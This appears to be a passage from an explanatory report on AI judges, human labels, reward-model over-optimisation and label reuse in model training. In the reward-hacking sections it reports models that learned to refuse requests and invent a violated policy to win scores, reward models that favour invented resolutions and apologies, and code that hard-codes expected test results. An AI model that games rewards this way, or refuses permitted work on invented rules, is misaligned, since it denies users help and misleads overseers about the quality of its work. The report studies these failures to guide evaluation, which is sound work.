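Agreement rates can be misleading. If people pass 90% of outputs and an AI judge passes 90% of them at random, the two agree 82% of the time. The judge has no overall bias, but its labels are uncorrelated with people's, so using it saves no human labels.

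When people and the judge each choose each of two options half the time, the correlation between their choices is twice the agreement rate minus one. If GDPval's comparisons fit this description, its grader's 66% agreement would mean a correlation of 0.32 and a saving of only about 10%. A second expert's labels, at 71% agreement, would save only about 18%, because so much of the variation comes from the experts themselves. On TASTE's research proposals, Fable 5's 60% agreement implies a saving of 4%.

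The weighted method still has trouble with very small samples, because the company has to estimate the correction and the best weight from the same few human labels. Shen and colleagues propose estimating the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, while restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This allows a little bias in exchange for less variance. In their tests, the basic version cut the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

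### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using the same random samples of pass-or-fail labels can beat weighted prediction-powered inference. They also proved that ρ² is at most one-half when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many AI labels the company collects.

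If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge makes ten mistakes in grading them, the most useful judge would catch all ten wrong answers but also fail ten right ones. Every answer it passes is right. An answer it fails has only a 50% chance of being wrong, so people still have to check it. Failed answers make up 20% of the total and each has a variance of 0.25, so the average variance across all answers is 0.05. Without the judge it was 0.09, so the reduction is 44%. A judge that passed some wrong answers among its ten mistakes would reduce the variance less.

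In practice the savings were often much smaller than the limit. On MMLU, judges more than doubled the value of a human label only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4 came close to doubling that value for some models. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on which of the two is more accurate.

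A company can save more than half of its human labels if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many mistakes can make each human label worth at most four. This might happen in several situations:

- The task is much harder to do than to check. Finding a bug may take hours, while checking a proposed fix against good tests takes seconds.
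- The company has deployed a cheap model and can afford a much better one as the judge.
- The company has enough past labels to train a specialised judge for the task, though it has to keep checking that judge as the model changes.

Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict also helps. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities on MMLU, it slightly more than doubled the value of human labels for a model five points less accurate than the judge. The gain was less than double for Claude 3.5, which was better than the judge. Grouping similar cases before sampling can help too, but Dorner and colleagues found that for frontier models, grouping with a judge rarely gained more than a factor of two over grouping without one.

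The limit applies to any cheap label, including one from a person. If badly instructed contractors are less accurate than the model, their labels can't replace more than half of the experts' labels either. But the limit only concerns estimating a model's average score, so a judge can still be used to pick out suspicious answers for people to read.

### Common biases and when to correct them

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without requiring an explanation of why the AI judge is wrong. The causes of its errors matter more when a company trains on the judge's labels or lets it decide live cases, because each individual label then has an effect.

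Formatting is one reason AI labels differ from human judgments. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five older AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap between the people and the most extreme AI judges is large.

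The order of the answers is easier to test, because a company can swap them and rerun the judge without human time. Soumik found almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical. On TASTE, however, swapping two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Order may matter more when the judge has to choose but can't identify the better answer. Soumik also had judges reason step by step, score the answers on five criteria, and compare them in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts conflicted. This combination raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

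Judges may also favour their own work. Dorner and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models rated their own outputs more highly than those of other models. But when Soumik's judges compared answers from Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently favour their own family. A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. To find out, a company needs people to compare the same answers blind, and then has to check whether the judge tends to favour its own family when it disagrees with them.

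Once a company knows that a judge likes long answers, it is natural to subtract the effect of length from the scores. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this can backfire. They start from the formula for predicting choices that reward models use, and add a term for the judge's bias:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + c(x_A − x_B))),

where q is an answer's quality, x records whether it is elaborate, and c is how much the judge favours elaborate answers. (The full version has another term for order.) Suppose A is elaborate, B is terse, and the judge picks A 73% of the time. Perhaps A is one point better and the judge is unbiased. Or perhaps the two are equally good and the judge has a one-point bias. Both explanations predict the same choices, and Xu and colleagues prove that no number of further comparisons by the judge can separate them.

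Software that appears to estimate the bias therefore relies on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better or worse than terse ones. Xu and colleagues tested the correction on pools of 30 answers built to satisfy this assumption. The judge had to find the five fully correct answers in each pool. For five cheaper judges with a clear bias, the correction increased the share found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for the most capable judges. For a simulated judge with no bias, it lowered the share from 86% to 79%.

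When elaborate answers really were better, the correction removed some of their advantage. It did harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. This explains why the correction helped on LLMBar, a test full of attractive but wrong answers, and hurt on SummEval and Nectar, two other sets of AI-written text.

A few human labels can be enough to decide whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues apply it only if it brings the AI judge's labels closer to people's on at least ten trusted items. In 6,000 trials, no correction that should have been rejected passed this check, though they conclude only that the true rate of such mistakes is 6% or less.

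They also suggest showing the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, to separate its preference for elaboration from its assessment of the content. People should compare those pairs too. If they choose the elaborate version 57% of the time and the judge chooses it 90% of the time, the company should correct the judge towards 57%, because correcting it to 50% would remove a preference that the company's users share.

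## Testing old judgments on new models and new tasks

A company that has paid for thousands of human judgments will want to keep using them when it updates its model or gives the model new tasks. Whether it can keep using them depends on what has changed since people made them.

### What makes a label out of date

Take the ratings that staff gave last year to ticket summaries. Three kinds of change could spoil them:

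- The model's outputs change. The old model often left out refund requests. The new one includes them but sometimes invents a resolution, which few of last year's summaries did.
- The questions change. The company starts selling subscriptions, and customers write in about renewals and cancellations that no rated ticket mentioned.
- The standard changes. Managers decide that every summary must include the order number, so many summaries that passed last year would now fail.

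Old ratings remain true but become less relevant when the outputs or questions are new, whereas a new standard makes some of them false. A model trained on those ratings would learn the old standard. The standard can change even within a single contract, since buyers refine their instructions in the early weeks.

A company can check whether its standard has changed using only old outputs. People label 100 of the old summaries again under today's instructions, without seeing the old ratings. If two people following the same instructions normally agree 90% of the time, and the new labels match the old ones only 75% of the time, the standard has probably changed. Changes in outputs and questions are harder to test because the company needs people to judge the new work.

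### Why developers prefer labels on the model's own outputs

Suppose a model answers refund questions either curtly but correctly or warmly but vaguely. A label comparing those two answers shows which one training should make more likely. If the label compares two answers from another model instead, it may not show which of this model's answers to make more likely, because this model might never write either of the answers compared. Researchers call labels on the current model's own outputs "on-policy".

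In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training models in several languages, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on comparisons of its own answers. When it trained on comparisons of a different model's answers, the gains reached at most 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. Reward models have a similar problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different family than the model in training, or had learned from a different mix of prompts. In those cases, reward models with top scores on the benchmark often didn't help.

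But labeling a model's own outputs is not always best. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...?*, trained three models on comparisons of each model's own answers or on comparisons from an existing collection. An AI model supplied all the labels. The table shows how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers after training, adjusted for length.

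| Model | Before training | After training on the collection | After training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The strongest model gained three times as much from labels on its own answers as from the collection, while the two weaker ones gained more from the collection. But after one round of training on the collection, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3 from more of the collection. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs variety, and benefits from labels on its own answers once it has improved. If a company is building on a capable model, that model has probably improved enough already.

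Labelling a model's outputs throughout training is expensive because judges must be available the whole time. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer labels one batch of the model's outputs before training starts and mixes it with older data. Answers that people write for a model to imitate stay useful longer. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that these answers don't need to resemble the model's own outputs, since imitation doesn't involve choosing between two outputs.

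### The shelf life of a trained judge

Companies often train an AI judge on old labels and then apply it to newer models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges last. The researchers took about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and had nine models attempt each one 20 times. The weaker, mostly older models got 17% to 26% right, and the stronger ones got 42% to 50%.

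The researchers built pairs from these attempts, each with one right and one wrong answer by the same model to the same problem. They trained some judges on 70,000 pairs from weak models and others on 70,000 pairs from strong models, using the same problems for both. They then tested each judge on new pairs. A judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

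The experiment used three judge models and three training methods. The first method trained the models to imitate explanations that reached the correct verdict. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained them to favour good explanations over bad ones. The third combined the two. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The table gives the range of results in percentage points.

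| Comparison | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak models' answers: change in score when it moves to strong models' answers | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Strong models' answers: gain from retraining the judge on strong models' answers | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Weak models' answers: change from the same retraining | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Change when the judge moves from problems it trained on to new ones | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

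Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. The judges may have gone out of date, or the stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot. Without that training, the same judge models also did worse on the strong models' mathematics answers, by 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. So nearly all of the fall could come from the difficulty of the answers.

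The gains from retraining are better evidence of ageing. Judges trained on strong models' mathematics answers beat judges trained on weak models' answers by about four points on average when both judged strong models. The gain was at most two points for judges that only imitated explanations, and between four and 7.6 points for the rest. The retrained judges lost only about one point on weak models' answers, so judges transfer better to older models than to newer ones. A company that retrains its judge for a new model can usually use the retrained judge on the old model too.

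Singh and colleagues also tried updating an old judge with a shorter round of further training on strong models' answers. They conclude that this removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch, but their scores don't support that. On strong models' mathematics answers, the old judges scored 34%, 55% and 65%, the updated judges 37%, 55% and 66%, and the judges trained from scratch 41%, 59% and 70%. The update raised one judge's score by three points and the other two by one point or less.

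Judges' performance dropped most on new problems. In mathematics, 17 of 18 judges did worse on problems they had not trained on, and the biggest judge model lost up to ten points. A company that tests its judge on questions from the judge's training data will therefore get an inflated result, even if the answers are new. The company can still reuse old questions when their labels are out of date by running them through the current model and having people judge the new answers.

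The smaller changes on MMLU-Pro suggest that judges go out of date at different speeds in different subjects, so a company can't set one expiry date for all of its tasks. The experiment also covers only changes in outputs and questions. The standard for a correct mathematics answer stayed the same throughout, but a support team may change its standard for a good answer.

### How training wears out a reward model

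Training changes a model's outputs, so a reward model can become outdated within a single training run. The scores it gives keep rising while the quality of the outputs stops improving and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how it happens. A model writes three kinds of ticket summary. Before training, 49% are complete, and people would accept 90% of those. Another 49% are vague, and people would accept 60% of them. The other 2% contain an invented resolution, and people would accept only 40% of them. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the acceptance rate, plus 0.4 for an invented resolution, which it wrongly counts as thoroughness. Complete summaries therefore score 0.54, vague ones 0.36, and those with an invented resolution 0.64.

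The score correctly ranks complete summaries above vague ones on 98% of outputs. But under the training formula described earlier, the invented resolutions come to dominate the outputs as β, the strength of training, rises.

| β | Average score | Summaries people would accept | Invented resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 74% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 82% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 78% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.63 | 47% | 86% |

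Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces vague summaries with complete ones, but harder training does damage that the average score can't show. A test before training wouldn't have shown much either, since a random sample of 200 summaries would contain only about four invented resolutions.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gap between score and true quality grows predictably with the amount of optimisation, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts. Experiments with newer methods have produced the same result. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, while accuracy on 84 separate test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, on a larger test of 320 questions, the model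 got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

A fall in quality is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the top-scoring answers does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour answers that training can produce more of. These errors can be arbitrary. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

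A better AI judge may only delay the problem or hide it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true standard. They trained smaller judges to copy its scores, then trained other models to score well with those judges. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The two kinds agreed with the large model almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but had very different effects in training. Models trained with the immediate judges followed the familiar pattern, in which scores from their own judge rose while scores from the large model fell.

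Models trained by the reasoning judges kept getting high scores from the large model too. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models had learned to refuse a request, make up a policy that the request supposedly violated, and then add an assessment praising the refusal. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, used this trick to win about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing test, with another AI model, GPT-4.1, as judge. A company that relied entirely on AI judges would have thought the training a great success and missed a trick that a few people reading the outputs would have spotted immediately.

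*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites an analysis by Wolf and colleagues, who found that collecting new human feedback during training and repeatedly retraining the reward model on it slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

### Carrying judgments from easy tasks to hard ones

Some tasks are so difficult that few people can judge them, and a company may hope that judgments from easier tasks will carry over. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied weak-to-strong generalisation by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, which imitates a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. In 2024, Hase and colleagues studied easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model learns from correct labels on easy questions and then answers harder ones.

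Researchers often measure success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a strong model trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a strong model that reaches 70% when trained on the weak supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap.

In a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods of this kind on a set of chat comparisons, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and found a method that recovered 97%. The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. Both worked for checking mathematics, but only one worked for checking code. One of the agents' best methods was also tried on Anthropic's production system,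 where it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a good enough signal from the production model, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried to make these methods fail. Their easy-to-hard method trained a simple classifier to detect true statements from a model's internal activity. The training statements were about which of two numbers was larger, and the hope was that the classifier would then recognise correct answers to harder questions. They compared it with methods that used no correct labels at all, in three difficult situations:

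- Something else stood out more than the truth. When the task was to sort political statements into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- Almost all the examples were of one kind, as when a company looks for rare malicious commands among thousands of safe ones.
- Some questions had no correct answer. Methods were often at least as confident about political opinions as about school mathematics.

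No method did reliably well in any of these situations, and combining methods helped only sometimes. The models were fairly old, and the study didn't cover methods that retrain the whole model, so newer approaches might do better. But a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that people use such methods precisely when they have no correct labels for the task they care about, so a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious harm. That warning applies to any transferred judgment.

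### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the quality of a reply to an angry customer. If training a model on checkable tasks also made it better at open-ended ones, a company would need far fewer human judgments. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They varied only the prompts and the source of the reward.

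| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics prompts, answers checked by software | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat with a reward model that had learned from human preferences improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But mathematics training with a software checker improved conversation less than half as much as chat training did. A model of the same size trained on far more checkable questions, 230,000 from many subjects, still fell short of chat training, scoring 30.3% on conversation.

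These results suggest that human judgments on open-ended tasks are worth more than the same number on tasks that software can check. However, the experiment used a raw model with a lot of easy improvement left, and 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code. Chat training may not add another eight points to a model that is already good at mathematics. Also, only AI judges scored the conversations.

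Some "fuzzy" tasks, which have no objective check, are harder to judge than others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) separates those that people can judge reliably, such as writing, from those that they can't, such as some kinds of research. Models have become good writers, and people sometimes take that as a sign that training on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones in general. The paper argues that reliable human feedback helped models improve at writing, and that the harder tasks lack such feedback. Jan Leike of Anthropic likewise writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending much of 2025 on them. The team isn't sure why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve.

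### Refreshing a judge during training

At many companies, experts can judge the work but only have time to judge a little of it. Ye and Benton (2026) studied two such tasks in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. The researchers used a much stronger model in place of a human expert, and it wrote a detailed review of each piece and scored it.

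Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton then tried to recover those gains with a cheaper judge, based on the same model that wrote the stories and plans.

| Method | Gain recovered on stories | Gain recovered on plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, never updated | 8% | 39% |
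| Cheap judge with scoring guidelines rewritten during training | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Cheap judge retrained on fresh expert reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Without updates, over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. Rewriting the guidelines helped only with stories, and mostly the first time. Retraining the judge on fresh reviews worked much better, but only when the reviews included the expert's reasons. When Ye and Benton retrained a judge on the scores alone, over-optimisation returned within 200 steps after every update. Asking human experts to write a few sentences with each score may be worth the extra time.

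The study ran each method only once or twice. A real expert would be less consistent than a model and might have blind spots that a model doesn't share, so the savings with human experts could be quite different. Still, the study shows that a modest number of fresh judgments, spread over training, can provide much of the benefit of a very large number.

### The refresh test

All of this evidence comes from other companies' models and tasks, so a company has to run its own test before relying on old judgments. Suppose it has a reward model trained on people's ratings of meeting summaries and wants to use it on ticket summaries. It could proceed as follows:

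1. Draw 200 of the current model's ticket summaries at random and have people label them, with reasons, without seeing the reward model's scores.
2. Have a second person label 50 of them independently, to find out how much agreement to expect.
3. Score the same 200 summaries with the reward model and calculate the correlation between its scores and the human labels.
4. Accept, refresh or discard the reward model, using a rule chosen before anyone sees the results.

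If the company has old labels but no reward model, it can use them to train or prompt an AI judge and test the judge instead. The same test works for a new language or subject. A company with labels only on English tickets should treat Spanish tickets as a separate task until it has checked on a sample that the scores carry over.

The rule should rest on correlation because prediction-powered inference can correct a constant error in the scores. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of the human labels, as shown earlier, so suppose the company decides that anything lower isn't worth keeping. With 200 labels, the measured correlation could easily be off by 0.12 or more in either direction, which leads to these cut-offs:

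| Correlation in the sample | What it implies | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.42 | The true figure is very probably above 0.3 | Accept the scores for measurement |
| 0.17 to 0.42 | It could be on either side of 0.3 | Refresh: retrain on the new labels, then test on a new sample |
| Below 0.17 | The true figure is very probably below 0.3 | Discard the scores and use fresh labels |

More labels would narrow the middle band. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 to measure a correlation cleanly. A company could also set a higher threshold for tasks where errors do more harm. For tasks with very rare errors, 200 labels are still too few, so pharmacists should keep reading the medication answers.

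When scores are inaccurate, the company can look for the cause by having people judge the new model's answers to old questions. If the scores are accurate on those answers but not on answers to new questions, the new questions are the problem, and the company should collect labels on the new topics. If the scores are also inaccurate on the old questions, and relabelling old outputs has ruled out a change in the judging standard, the model's outputs have probably changed too much.

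A good correlation with expert scores is not enough to make a reward model safe for training. In Ye and Benton's later rounds, the cheap judge's scores were sometimes positively correlated with the expert's, yet training on them still made the stories worse. The company therefore has to repeat the check during training. When Ye and Benton used scoring guidelines, they trained for 50 steps at a time, collected 100 expert scores, and updated the judge if their average had fallen by at least one standard deviation. They included those 100 reviews in the data for the update.

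A company using passes and fails could adapt this rule. If people pass about 90% of outputs, the difference between two checks of 100 outputs has a standard deviation of about four points, even when the underlying pass rate has not changed. Stopping training whenever the pass rate falls by four points would therefore interrupt it needlessly at about one check in six. These interruptions are worth accepting because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. The company should also keep a copy of the model from each check so that it can go back to the last good one.

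## Choosing a default source of labels for each task

Once a company has estimated the cost of its errors and tested its AI judge and old labels, it can choose a default source for each task, which will label most of the outputs. Some tasks can also use an automatic check, which is software that tests an output against a fixed rule and involves no judgment. For example, a check might run a piece of code and compare the result with the correct one.

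### Five questions, in order

The company asks these questions about each task and stops at the first one that settles the default.

1. Do errors cost so much that checking every output pays for itself, or does a legal or safety minimum require it? If so, people judge every output before anyone uses it.
2. Can software check most of what matters? If so, use the automatic check, and have people judge what it can't measure.
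3. Is the task new? If people have labelled fewer than 200 of the current model's outputs, use fresh human judgments until they have.
4. Does a written standard settle most cases? If not, use people, or a reward model trained on their past comparisons if it has passed the refresh test.
5. Have AI labels passed their test against human judgments? If so, use them. If not, use people.

Potential harm comes first because an AI judge can do well in tests and still miss the one answer in 200 that does serious harm. Automatic checks come before newness because they don't depend on past labels, so they work as well on the first output as on the ten-thousandth. Newness comes before the written standard because whoever wrote the standard had older work in mind.

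The fourth question is the hardest to answer honestly, because most managers believe their guidelines are clear. To test this, two reviewers can separately judge the same 100 outputs and note which rule decided each one. If they cite a rule and reach the same verdict on at least 80, the standard settles most cases. Agreement alone would not show this, because reviewers will also agree often when nearly every output passes. The cut-offs of 80 and 200 are rules of thumb, and a company should raise them for tasks where errors are serious.

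### Defaults for the four tasks

The table applies the questions to the invented company, using assumed review times and hourly rates. A person takes one minute to check a ticket summary and three minutes to check a refund, at $30 an hour. An engineer takes 20 minutes to check a code change, at $120 an hour. A medication check costs $6 of a pharmacist's time plus about $10 for making someone wait.

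| Task | Expected loss per output | Cost of a human check | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication questions | $25 | $16 | A pharmacist reads every answer |
| Code changes | $0.15 | $40 | Automatic tests |
| Refund decisions | $0.80 | $1.50 | AI labels where the refund policy settles the claim, people elsewhere |
| Ticket summaries | $0.02 | $0.50 | AI labels |

For medication, the first question settles the choice. Having pharmacists read all 10,000 answers costs about $160,000 a month and prevents up to $250,000 of harm. The pharmacists also find about 50 wrong answers a month, so after a few months the company can test an AI judge properly. It could then release some answers unread if the judge could pick out a group in which fewer than one in 310 was wrong. If pharmacists read 940 randomly chosen answers from that group and found no errors, the company could be about 95% confident that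 the group met this limit. A pharmacist would still have to read every answer about children's doses.

Code changes don't need any questions after the second. Having an engineer read all 200,000 changes would cost $8 million a month to prevent losses of $30,000. Engineers should review changes that could bring down payments or logins, and judge qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether a colleague can understand the code. They should also read some of the changes that pass the tests, because a model can learn to satisfy a test without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected result straight into the code.

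Refund claims that the policy settles need a different default from those it doesn't. Suppose the policy settles 85% of claims, and the rest depend on questions such as whether a photo shows damage or ordinary wear. If half of the month's 1,000 errors fall among those 7,500 unsettled claims, each has an expected loss of $2.67. A $1.50 check is then worth making if reviewers catch more than 56% of the errors. The other 42,500 claims have an expected loss of 47 cents each, so AI labels are the better default there, provided they have passed their test.

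Ticket summaries reach the last question. The judge described earlier fails 5% of good summaries and passes 30% of bad ones. When 4% of summaries are bad, its correlation with people is about 0.48, which is good enough for measurement. But having people check every summary it fails would lose money. The judge would fail 76,000 summaries a month, of which only 28,000 would be bad. Checking all 76,000 would cost $38,000 and prevent at most $14,000 of losses. Having the model rewrite the failed summaries would be much cheaper.

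### Written standards and learned preferences

A company can tell an AI judge what to look for by giving it a written standard, often called a rubric. A reward model instead learns unwritten criteria from people's comparisons. It can incorporate far more human judgments than a rubric can, but some of what it learns from them may be unwanted.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe how OpenAI tried to recover those hidden criteria. One model writes many candidate rubrics. An AI judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the rubric scores well if the judge's choices match the reward model's. Training then makes the first model more likely to write rubrics like the high scorers, and its next instructions include feedback on earlier attempts. The aim is to find the rubric that minimises the average of

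KL(P_reward model(A beats B), P_judge(A beats B, given the rubric)),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. If the reward model gives A a 90% chance of winning, a judge that gives it 60% has a KL of about 0.23, and one that gives it 85% has a KL of about 0.01.

OpenAI compared two reward models, one trained on judgments from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on judgments from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the users' model ranked concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and rated them highly even if they had minor inaccuracies. It also rewarded a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. It rated a well-aimed question above a guess.

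The experts' preferences had oddities too. Their rubric called for answers in the user's language, but the model's listed biases included accepting the wrong language if the answer read naturally. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast isn't purely between users and experts. The rubrics also leave about a quarter of the reward model's choices on the users' data unexplained, since a judge following them agreed with the model about 76% of the time.

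A third reward model was trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked. It scored a better-looking page with broken buttons above a plainer one. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the raters were judging appearance. A company can use different sources of labels for different qualities of the same output. In this case, people can judge the design, and software can click the buttons to check whether the page works.

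The experiment also hints that a standard should have few overrides. Early rubrics for the experts' model had elaborate ones, such as a cap on the total score if an answer contained an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these and matched the reward model better. Sodhi and colleagues say they don't yet know whether editing an unwanted preference out of a rubric and training on the edited version produces a better assistant.

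### How developers have divided the work

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early division of labelling work between people and AI. People compared answers for helpfulness, while a model compared them for harmlessness using a short list of written principles. Anthropic trained a single reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons and 183,000 AI ones. Contractors judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was also less evasive.

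The split fits the fourth question fairly well. A company can write down much of what it counts as harmful, but whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person asking wanted.

Google researchers compared the two sources in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) by training models on comparisons made by either people or an AI, then asking people to judge the results. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time, and the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. In the harmlessness test, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels, against 76% from the model trained on human labels. Ordinary raters could judge all these tasks, so the near-ties are weak evidence about specialist work.

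For mathematics and code, automatic checks now supply many of the labels. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason using only fixed rules, which rewarded correct final answers, code that passed its tests and output in the right format. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek avoided reward models for this training because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes, but still used them for general conversation when it trained the finished product, R1. People still have to supply problems with known answers, but each good problem can be used to check any number of attempts.

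Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had its Kimi K2 model (2025) judge its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria. During training, Moonshot kept updating this judge with results from tasks that software could check, hoping that a better grasp of correct answers would also make it a better judge of open-ended ones. The weak transfer from mathematics training to conversation, described earlier, is a reason for caution.

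The remaining human annotators are becoming more specialised, at least at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had laid off at least 500 generalist annotators. xAI said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine. These changes make sense if AI labels can handle the generalists' work, but they aren't evidence that AI labels can.

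### What developers don't disclose

Outsiders can learn little about these choices from Anthropic's recent documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes hiring workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the work in almost the same words. Neither description includes the number of labels or how Anthropic divides them between tasks.

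Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 adds other sources of feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, chats that users have allowed Anthropic to use, and employees' use of internal models. It puts the whole text collection at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gives no figure for human labels.

For Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 5, which looked for behaviour such as deception, experts read hundreds of transcripts, while automatic screening covered 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says it may skip some costly studies for models that don't advance the frontier, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It explains that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk, which is a good reason to save experts' time.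 Developers seldom publish their reasons for such decisions.

Few developers publish how many human labels each task gets or why. The InstructGPT and *Constitutional AI* papers gave totals in 2022 but did not break them down across the thousands of tasks that a current model performs. Published information therefore cannot show that any developer's allocation was optimal. Even complete figures could show this only if the developer had also tried dividing the same hours differently among tasks.

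### Meta's automated product reviews

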